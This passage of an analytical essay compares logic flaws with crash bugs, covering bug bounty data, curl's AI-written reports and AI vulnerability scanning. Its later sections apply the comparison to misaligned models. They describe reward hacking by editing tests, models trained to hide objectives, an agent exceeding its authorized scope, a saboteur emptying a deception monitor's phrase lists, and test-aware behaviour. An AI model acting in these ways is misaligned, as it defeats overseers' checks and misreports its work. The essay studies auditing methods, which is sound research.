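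Programs also pay hunters only for bugs in the systems they put in scope. Of the researchers HackerOne surveyed in 2025, 96% worked on web applications, 14% on desktop software and 6% on blockchain systems. This focus on web applications probably explains why none of the 13 types is a memory error. The data can show how IDOR compares with cross-site scripting, but they provide almost no evidence on how logic flaws compare with crash bugs.

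Automated tools affect bug bounty figures by removing flaws before hunters look for them. Suppose a website has 60 cross-site scripting flaws and 40 missing ownership checks, and hunters find half of each. They report 30 and 20, so ownership flaws make up 40% of the reports. The next year, the company scans a similar site before launch and removes 50 of the 60 scripting flaws. Hunters again find half of what remains and report 5 and 20, so the ownership share rises to 80%, even though the number of ownership flaws and the hunters' skill at finding them haven't changed.

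This effect can raise IDOR's share but not the number of IDOR reports, which also grew. More IDOR reports could mean that applications contain more of these flaws, that more applications are in scope, or that hunters spend more time looking for IDOR because the scripting flaws have run out. HackerOne takes the growth as evidence that authorization is where "attackers are concentrating", but its data come from invited researchers rather than criminals.

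Counts of paid bug bounty reports don't show how easy a flaw is to find, because programs normally reward only the first person to report it. If 30 people report the same missing ownership check and one person reports a subtle pricing error, the platform records one paid flaw of each type. The number of duplicate reports would be useful evidence of difficulty, but platforms rarely publish it by type.

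### OWASP's data

OWASP bases its Top 10 on a different sort of data. For the 2025 edition, security companies and other contributors supplied test results from over 2.8 million applications. For each weakness, they reported how many applications they had tested and in how many they found it at least once. OWASP ignores repeats within an application because tools list every instance of a flaw, while manual testers tend to list it only once.

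Broken access control ranks first in OWASP's list, with 3.73% of tested applications affected on average. Cryptographic failures rank fourth despite a slightly higher rate of 3.80%, because OWASP also considers how easy the weaknesses are to exploit and how much harm they do. It takes scores for both from about 175,000 CVE records.

The 3.73% figure for broken access control is probably an average over the category's 40 weaknesses, because contributors supplied figures for each weakness separately. The share of applications with at least one of these weaknesses would then be higher, perhaps much higher.

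OWASP fills only eight of the ten places in its Top 10 from data, because the data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically. A survey of practitioners decides the other two. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* reports 221 respondents. They voted strongly for software supply chain failures, such as a compromised library, and this category ranked third though it had the fewest occurrences in the data. They also voted for security logging failures, which OWASP expects always to be underrepresented in the data.

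OWASP's rate for broken access control is probably too low because the makers of several automated tools contributed data, including Semgrep, whose analyzer found none of the vulnerabilities in the ABSENTIA benchmark. HackerOne's data have roughly the opposite bias, since they cover what bug bounty hunters found after companies had run their own tools. Access control is at or near the top in both datasets, which is good evidence that such flaws are common but doesn't show who is needed to find them.

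### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

The project that develops curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, started a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. The bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The Stack found only $16,300 on curl's HackerOne page, less than a fifth of that total. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid curl's rewards for many years, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

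In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports that curl received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, as people submitted large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. These reports took a lot of time to disprove. Stenberg ended the rewards to remove the incentive for sending them, though he acknowledged that they might keep coming.

curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, without rewards, and by April it was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. The reports were now mostly good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the confirmed rate was back at 15–16% and that almost every report involved AI. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people from sending bad reports, but AI models also improved over the same months, and maintainers of many other projects noticed a similar change. HackerOne's finding that lower rewards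 bring fewer reports did not hold for curl. That finding came from years when a good report usually took a person days of work.

HackerOne's published totals include only valid reports, so false reports barely affect them. Accurate AI-written reports, however, can raise the totals without any increase in the number of flaws. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson, who works at the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, makes a similar point about all historical vulnerability data, which come from a time when finding flaws was expensive.

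curl's later record shows how much such counts depend on the people who receive the reports. The project accepted none in July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. In late October it was receiving about ten a day, and it decided to move all reports of low or medium severity to its public GitHub page. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). When such a report still arrives on HackerOne, the project closes it there as merely "informative". Anyone who looks only at HackerOne will see curl's vulnerabilities almost disappear.

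The curl project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one got the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg attributes the low rate to the AI being too quick to label bugs as vulnerabilities, but adds that the project now rejects some unlikely problems that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. The 11% rate is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 15%, which was measured under the old standard.

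Other organizations are changing their programs. GitHub has split its bounty program into a public and a private one (Hale, *GitHub restructures bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). The bounty platform HackenProof now sorts 70% of its submissions without a human (CoinLab, *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports*, 2026). On such platforms, a "valid" report may increasingly mean one that an AI system accepted.

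### Who or what found the flaw

HackerOne (2025) counts more than 1,100 reports submitted by autonomous agents, over 560 of them valid. According to Williams, 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting flaws. This fits the traditional claim that machines find surface-level flaws and people find the rest, but the agents produced less than 1% of the year's valid reports, and their operators may have aimed them at cross-site scripting because it is easy to confirm. The figures also end in June 2025, before the models that found most of the logic flaws described in earlier sections.

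The other 99% came from accounts that HackerOne doesn't class as autonomous, but the people using those accounts may still have used automated tools. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 67% of researchers said they used AI or automation, and 58% said the AI tools of the time were weak at finding business logic flaws. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Public records rarely show whether a researcher used AI or automation. The feed of another platform, YesWeHack, lists each report's submitter, type of weakness, status and date, but not how the weakness was found.

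The data show that bounty hunters find thousands of access-control and business logic flaws a year that the systems' owners had missed. But they don't show how many of these flaws people found without automation, since an IDOR report could come from a person's careful study, an automated replay of requests or an agent. Platforms could learn more by asking submitters how they found each flaw, although curl's experience suggests that many wouldn't answer honestly. When the project required reporters to declare their use of AI, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN. A better test would give people and agents the same applications and amount of time, and count the flaws each group misses.

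## Does finding these flaws require a human?

Test scores alone can't settle whether finding logic flaws takes a human. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that researchers often assess them in ways that don't allow comparison. It helps to examine the reasoning behind the traditional claim as well, which has four steps:

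1. A logic flaw violates what people intended the system to do.
2. People mostly don't write that intent in a form that tools can check.
3. Finding the flaw therefore means working out the intent from code, documents and context.
4. Only people can do that.

The steps about intent hold up well, with some exceptions. The claim that only people can work it out does not.

### Intent, written and unwritten

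Code can work as its programmers intended and still be flawed because it defeats the purpose of another part of the system. Linux loads its kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random place in memory so that attackers won't know where anything is. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a place where the kernel gives one of its own addresses to ordinary programs. The programmers intended this, but it undoes the protection.

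Sometimes nobody had any intent about the case that a flaw involves. CouchDB's developers had probably never thought about a new user who registers with two lists of roles, though any of them would have said, if asked, that such a user shouldn't become an administrator. Intent therefore has to include the answers that responsible people would give to questions nobody has asked them. By this definition, it's hard to think of a logic flaw that doesn't violate somebody's intent, but some intent isn't settled until somebody asks about it.

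People write down some of what software is supposed to do. Login standards are public, and almost every financial contract shares the rule that strangers shouldn't be able to take other people's money. Language models can also check software against rules written in ordinary prose. If a developer's guide says customers may see only their own invoices, a fuzzer can't use that sentence, but a model can check the invoice page against it. The claim that intent is mostly unwritten is therefore weaker than it was, though many companies never wrote such a rule down.

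A few tools, such as Waler and the profit tests for smart contracts, find logic flaws without working out what a program is meant to do, but people build their own understanding into those tools in advance. When nobody supplies that understanding, finding the flaws is much harder, as Anthropic's test on 21 known logic bugs showed.

### What models have found

Many clear cases now show that AI models can also infer what code is meant to do. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found several ways to become an administrator of a web application without logging in. It had also found ways to log in without the password or the second-factor code, and flaws that let outsiders delete data or crash a service. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model recognizes that a login function is meant to admit only authorized users, even when the code contains a way around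 it.

At the time, readers had to take this on trust, because developers had not yet patched any of the web application flaws that Anthropic had reported and Carlini and colleagues therefore withheld the details. Anthropic (2026) now lists some comparable findings by Claude models on a public dashboard, including a complete authentication bypass in the messaging platform Rocket.Chat. Another flaw, in the source code host Gitea, let someone with a key take data from repositories that the key wasn't meant to open. It resembles the flaw in the shop's invoice page, because the key was genuine and the software failed to limit what it could reach. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, describes a later search of 25 projects that found silently disabled protections, which also cause no error.

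Login pages all have roughly the same purpose, though, so a model can recognize it from general knowledge. Rules specific to one application are a harder test, and results are mixed. ABSENTIA inferred enough unwritten policy to find most of the known flaws in its benchmark, whereas the best agent in Yang and colleagues' test found less than a quarter of the business-logic flaws in the short time it had. These results show that people aren't the only ones who can find such flaws, but they don't show that models find them reliably.

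The login company WorkOS has been using models to check its code against its own rules. More than a thousand scans since March have produced dozens of worthwhile findings, including several high-severity flaws that no other tool or manual review had caught. WorkOS estimates that an experienced researcher would normally take days to find such flaws.

The pipeline has three parts. The first chooses what to scan from a catalog of 24 products and about 150 features, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same code. The second, a scanner, maps how data moves through the chosen feature, works out what would count as a serious flaw there, proposes a few possible attacks, and checks each against the code. The third, a validator, rereads the code and, where safe, tries to reproduce the flaw in a disposable environment.

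Human expertise still helped a great deal, because WorkOS's engineers based the prompt on their own reasoning. But the prompt only instructed the model to check that each credential is tied to the right customer. The model had to work out for itself, from source code in several places, that two kinds of login code share the same records. A stronger reason for caution is that WorkOS judged its own system and doesn't know how many flaws the scans missed.

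WorkOS also found that the model did better when told that the code contained a serious flaw than when asked to look for one. Somewhat similarly, human reviewers in *Less is More* found far more vulnerabilities when told to focus on security.

The person who runs the model may need very little expertise, at least for some flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to look for flaws in a WordPress add-on. One model suggested add-ons that manage files, and he chose WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 active installations. He found, tested and reported a flaw in six hours, and an outside organization confirmed it a day later.

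That flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Practically every website needs protection against this, so Otto and his models could find the flaw with little knowledge of what WPIDE was for. Carlini and colleagues treat such flaws as similar to memory errors and separate from logic flaws. The experiment is good evidence that an amateur can now find a real vulnerability, but weak evidence about logic flaws. It was also a single attempt, and failed attempts are seldom published.

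In October 2026, researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that both had existed for decades and that an OpenAI model helped find one. Sabin doesn't specify whether they were memory errors or logic flaws. The case shows that a model can help find what experts had long missed, but not whether working out what code is intended to do requires a human.

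### Checking reports when nothing crashes

Finding a flaw includes confirming that it is real, and people still do much of this work. For memory errors, a sanitizer does it. When Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all were real. The researchers acknowledge that they don't have a check as nearly perfect as the sanitizer for logic flaws.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities in important software, provides a large record of people checking a model's reports. By May 2026, it had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* with later ones from Anthropic's dashboard.

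| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms confirmed most of the findings they reviewed. But the totals combine crash bugs and logic flaws, so they don't show how often the models' reports of logic flaws are correct. About two thirds of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November were for memory errors, and only about a dozen were for failures to check an identity, permission, signature or certificate.

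The overall rate could therefore be high even if the rate for logic flaws were much lower. Suppose that of every 1,000 findings the firms reviewed, 900 were crash bugs and 100 were logic flaws. If 891 of the crash bugs were real, an overall rate of 94.2% would mean that only 51 of the logic flaws were real. If the models were equally accurate on both types, about 94 would be. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rate for logic flaws because Anthropic keeps each flaw's type secret until the flaw's disclosure window closes.

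The reviewed findings were also unlikely to be a random sample, as Help Net Security points out, so a smaller share of the unchecked candidates may be real flaws. Even if every reviewed finding were real, that would not show how many flaws the models missed.

A "valid" finding may not be a flaw anyone wants to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate of valid findings includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, some of which are real bugs outside a project's threat model. For crash bugs, this is mostly a dispute about importance, but whether a logic flaw exists at all may depend on the threat model.

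People also make mistakes when they judge suspected flaws. In Finifter's experiment, reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones too. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Those bugs are also of mixed types, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a person's report needs less checking than a model's.

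VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical and counts only 217 fixes as of the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the dashboard shows 629. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

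Even by the larger count, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The other reports may still be correct, because patches take time and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Anthropic names human validation as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service sends many findings without an independent check, so maintainers have to check them.

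### Severity depends on facts outside the code

Models seem to be worse at judging how much a flaw matters than at explaining how it works. They overrated four of the seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL library, and early Glasswing results show the same tendency. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview rated eight of the first 27 flaws with CVE identifiers as critical, but only one was still rated critical after review. Compared with the later assessment, 13 of the 27 ratings were too high and one was too low.

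One of the overrated flaws was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks and keeps groups of users apart. The model rated it critical because an attacker could control another group's tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 on a ten-point scale, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium.

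By May, outside firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that severe. Anthropic's dashboard shows closer agreement, with outside firms matching the model exactly on 88% of 1,868 severity ratings. However, the dashboard sample includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it prioritizes severe ones, so it may leave out many that the firms downgraded.

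WorkOS improved its severity ratings by having the model list what an attacker could do after the attack but not before. Suppose a flaw lets an accountant at the shop read invoices. The accountant can already read them, so the flaw gives her nothing new. If a customer could exploit the same flaw, it would expose everyone's invoices. Judging severity therefore requires information about who already has access, which the code may not show.

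WorkOS keeps this information in written notes on trust boundaries, known protections and risks the company has accepted. When an engineer disagrees with the validator, an agent drafts a change to these notes or to the prompts, and an engineer has to approve it. WorkOS had merged more than 30 such changes by July and credits them with improving the system's judgment more than any new model has. This suggests that missing information was a larger problem than weak reasoning, at least at WorkOS.

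### Intent that no file contains

Some intentions are never recorded in the code or its documentation. Suppose the shop's owner promised a large customer by phone that the sales staff would not see the prices it pays. The website lets all staff read every invoice, as its design document specifies. A model that compared the code with the document would correctly find that they agree but miss the broken promise. If the owner had instead agreed by phone to let two related companies read each other's invoices, the model might report the shared access as a flaw.

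Privacy statutes are public, and a model may have better information about them than most auditors do. But it may have no record of which countries the shop sells to, or of a lawyer's approval for a particular use of customers' data. Customers' expectations are even harder to find in a file, yet the CVE rules on insecure default settings depend on what would surprise a user.

Most human finders are outsiders too, which weakens this argument for a human finder, though it looks like the best one remaining. A bounty hunter wouldn't know about the phone call, and neither would a hired auditor on her first day. Auditors learn such things by asking, as NVISO's testers did when they sent their client a list of forbidden actions. An agent can send the same list, provided someone at the company will answer it. The advantage therefore belongs to finders who have access to the company, whether they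 are people or models.

A human auditor may still be better at noticing what to ask. A short question to curl's maintainers would have prevented the report that reversed the right and wrong behavior. If someone records such answers, as WorkOS does, models can use the previously unwritten intent in the next scan.

Intended behavior can't be written down if nobody has decided what it is. An auditor who finds that the shop's staff can read one another's purchases may learn that the owner has never considered whether they should. A model or an outside auditor could propose a sensible rule, perhaps a better one than the owner would choose, but it wouldn't become the shop's policy until somebody with authority accepted it.

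### What people still settle

Deciding what to fix also involves more than confirming that a report is accurate. The curl maintainers considered most of the vulnerabilities they received from Anthropic's service to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg writes that AI tools tend to report problems that no user has run into, so fixing them is often less important. Some design flaws are mistakes in a shared standard, so several organizations have to agree on a fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual period before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027, but allows more time when a standard has to change.

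The company shortened the period partly because a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, which also makes human finders less necessary. Finding a logic flaw usually requires understanding what the system is for, as the traditional claim holds, whether the finder works that out or is told beforehand. But the finder doesn't have to be human, as that claim assumes. Models have often done this work, though nobody has measured how much they miss across ordinary applications. People still decide what the system was supposed to do when the evidence is unclear, how severe a flaw is for those who depend on it, and whether to fix it. Models can advise on these questions, but the people responsible for the system have to approve the answers.

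## Does misaligned model behavior resemble logic flaws or crash bugs?

Developers of language models have to look for misaligned behavior, which is behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend. If it resembles a crash bug, a developer can generate millions of conversations and have a program pick out the failures, but if it resembles a logic flaw, somebody first has to work out what the model should have done.

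### Three examples

Suppose the shop asks a coding model to repair its gift card refunds. One test repeats the auditor's double refund and expects a total of $120, but the shop pays out $220. The model changes the expected total to $220 instead of fixing `cancel_order`, so the test passes. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Training can encourage it, because a model rewarded whenever the tests pass earns as much for editing a test as for repairing the program. The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

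In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model a hidden goal. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes and for unnecessary decimal places. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. If a user asks this model for a risotto recipe, it may include chocolate without explaining why.

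The third example is an agent that exceeds its task. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). The headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, mentions access to apps without permission. Opening an app is as normal for an agent as requesting an invoice is for a customer, and it was wrong here only because nobody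 had authorized it.

None of these sources compares model behavior with software vulnerabilities, so the answers to the five questions below are inferences from their results. The table gives the usual answers for logic flaws and crash bugs.

| Question | Crash bug | Logic flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a signal that needs no knowledge of intent? | Yes, with a sanitizer | Rarely |
| Is the broken rule written down? | Yes, once for all programs | Often not |
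| Can one run show it? | Yes, with the right input | Usually, to someone who knows the rule |
| Does it have a location? | Yes, often a single instruction | Usually, even if it is a missing check |
| Does a repair remove its relatives? | Only if they share the repaired code | Only if they share the repaired code or design |

### Is there a signal that needs no knowledge of intent?

Misaligned behavior mostly resembles a logic flaw in this respect. The coding model writes valid code, the test runs without an error, and the model's closing message reads well. The software that runs the model works as built. Programmers often correct wrong tests, so the model's edit to the test is a fault only because the shop meant to refund $120.

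Whether other behaviors count as flaws depends even more on the developer's intent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 hidden behaviors for auditors to find. One is to always flatter the user in a sensible and appropriate way. A company that sells writing feedback would want to remove this habit, but one that sells birthday greetings might want to keep it.

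However, some failures have oracles that are easy to build. A developer can keep a second set of tests where the model can't reach them, and raise an alarm if the visible tests pass and the hidden ones fail. Practically no public chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent, so a program that recognizes such instructions works on any chatbot, much as one rule for SQL injection works on nearly any web application. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that public benchmarks can already measure many failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests. Developers search for such failures by automatically generating many prompts and having a program check the replies, which is close to fuzzing.

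Most of these oracles depend on someone having already specified the intended behavior. Hidden tests, for example, work only after a person has written down what the program should do. An OpenAI evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorized target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A program can count these cases because OpenAI decided in advance which target was authorized. Forbidden content is the main exception, because almost every developer has the same rule against it.

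Testers who have no standard of correct behavior can also compare a model with other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by looking for statistically significant differences between one company's model and its peers. This is differential testing, so it misses faults that the models share, as it did with certificate libraries. The result also depends on which peers the auditor chooses, and the method can only confirm a suspicion that someone already has about a particular subject.

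### Is the broken rule written down?

Developers do write rules for their models. Anthropic, for example, has a long document called Claude's constitution. Such documents describe intended behavior more fully than anything the shop wrote about its invoices, but they are in prose and have to cover every situation a model might meet.

A rule that an agent should stay within its task doesn't settle how far the task extends. If a user asks an agent to repair a website, it may be unclear whether the agent is allowed to restart the server or delete old backups to make room. Different users would answer differently, and most have never thought about it. The agent can ask, as human auditors do to find out what a client intended, and Jain's complaint was that GPT-6.1 Astra did not check back.

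Misaligned behavior is more like the logic flaws in login software than like crash bugs. With misaligned behavior and logic flaws, the general rule is public, but how it applies to a particular case often isn't. A sanitizer can apply the rule for crash bugs without interpretation.

### Can a single run show it?

A single transcript can show that a model edited a test or opened an app it had no permission to use, if the reader knows what the task allowed. Other behavior is visible only when someone compares runs. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. A kind review of a weak essay looks like politeness, so an auditor has to submit the same essay under two identities to find the bias, just as a tester has to compare two replies from the clinic's password-reset page.

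Models normally pick their words partly at random, which makes this harder. As with independent reviewers who all miss a flaw, the probability that *n* runs all look fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance of misbehavior in each run. At the older model's rate of 48%, five runs would all miss the behavior less than 4% of the time. At a rate of one in 1,000, even 1,000 runs would miss it 37% of the time. If a test finds no failures in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 runs, that is 1%, which would mean many failures in a product with millions of users.

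A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic report on an experiment in which researchers suppressed one of a Claude model's internal signals that it was being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more.

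One response is to make tests look like real use. OpenAI takes the openings of past conversations with users and has a new model continue them. These conversations contain far fewer hints of a test, and the continuations show what the model would do in ordinary traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that this method captures only behavior above a certain frequency, so the company still needs targeted tests for rare, serious failures.

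So some misaligned behavior is as easy to demonstrate as a crash. But a clean run is weaker evidence against misaligned behavior than against a logic flaw or crash bug, because a model can respond differently to the same input, while most programs do the same thing every time they get the same input in the same state.

### Does it have a location?

The comparison with logic flaws is weakest when it comes to locating the fault. An auditor can point to the database query in `show_invoice` and say which condition is missing. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody wrote its rules as code, so there may be no line that should have stopped it from editing the test.

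The software around the model does have code that can be repaired. The program that assigned rewards during training may have counted edited tests as successes, and a programmer can change that. The shop can also deny the coding model write access to the test files. This ordinary access control would have a definite place in the code and would prevent the edit whatever the model's output. It wouldn't change the model's tendency, which could show up next in a file the shop forgot to protect.

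### Does a repair remove its relatives?

Training a model against one type of misaligned behavior can also reduce other types, whereas a software patch that adds an ownership check to one page of the shop doesn't add the checks missing from its other pages. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models against a single type of covert action and then measured many types in 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

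The researchers think some of that improvement came from the models' greater awareness that they might be in a test, so part of it was probably not a repair. After the training, o3's output mentioned this possibility in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini's in 5.5%, up from 0.9%.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had good measurements, so the result doesn't show that agents could repair a failure nobody has described.

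The effects of bad training can spread in the same way. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Repairs may not last. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's scope test, and within weeks its planned successor did worse on an evaluation of authorized scope, though it's unclear whether this was the same test. Repairing a model can therefore remove more related flaws than patching a crash bug or a logic flaw, but it is harder to tell which ones are gone.

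### Auditing a model with a concealed goal

Marks and colleagues had four teams audit their model without telling them its hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. The losing team also lacked access to the model's internals, so the result alone can't show which kind of access mattered. But the data included the documents about chocolate and decimal places, and a team that found them had a written explanation of the model's odd habits. The models in Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs were in a similar position after the researchers had supplied the invariant. Auditors of an ordinary model can't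 count on finding a description of its faults, because nobody planted one.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from the openly available Llama 3.3. The model readily confessed until its last stage of training, when the researchers collected conversations in which it had given itself away and trained it to prefer answers that didn't. Afterwards, an automated questioner almost never got a confession, even when the researchers told it about the biases.

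Two less direct methods also failed. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other had it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. Marks and colleagues had got information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts with the first method and 11.4% with the second, but in the replication both rates were close to zero. Training a model to conceal its biases can thus defeat methods that work on a slightly different model, so a method's success in one audit is a poor guide to whether it will work in the next.

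### Automated auditors

Anthropic released an automated auditor called Petri in October 2025 because the number of possible behaviors far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. A person writes a short description of a scenario, one model turns it into a long conversation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript for worrying behavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests less obvious. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

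*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own auditing process. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing program that monitors other models for deception, emptied the lists of phrases that the program searched for, then reported that the service should restart successfully. Like software with a missing ownership check, the program ran without the protection it was meant to provide.

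Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenarios. A human auditor who read its reports and a selection of transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's summary and average scores alone were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for single transcripts were nearly always right, but averaging hid the clear cases because even the harmless models in this experiment misbehaved fairly often. Petri had detected the sabotage but not reported it prominently, so the auditor mostly contributed by reading the worst transcripts. This was an easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior.

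AuditBench is harder. It has 56 models, each with one of the 14 hidden behaviors and training not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigates each one and may make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent different tools and counted how often any guess was right:

| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
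| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A second model that prompts it in many ways to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes many plain texts for it to continue | 58.0% |

Like fuzzers, the best tools produced a wide variety of inputs, but the agent still had to interpret the outputs. Tools that looked inside the model were generally less useful. The difficulty of an audit also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. Models that learned it from documents were the easiest to audit, and the hardest were those that learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool raised the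 agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The AuditBench model closest to the test-editing example writes the expected answers straight into its code when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the result as a complete solution. One internal tool pointed to features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles even after seeing this clue. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis among so many, since checking one is easy. The models in the blind trials on logic bugs had a similar difficulty.

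A better agent would presumably have done better. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model to audit about as well as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Their first attempts failed because the auditor hacked the reward. It learned to manufacture alarming results when rewarded for them, and to announce conclusions it had not established when rewarded for naming the planted behavior. It worked better to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model, but they also had to include harmless models to keep false alarms low. The first two rewards were poor oracles for the quality of an audit, much as payment per report was for the quality of reports to curl.

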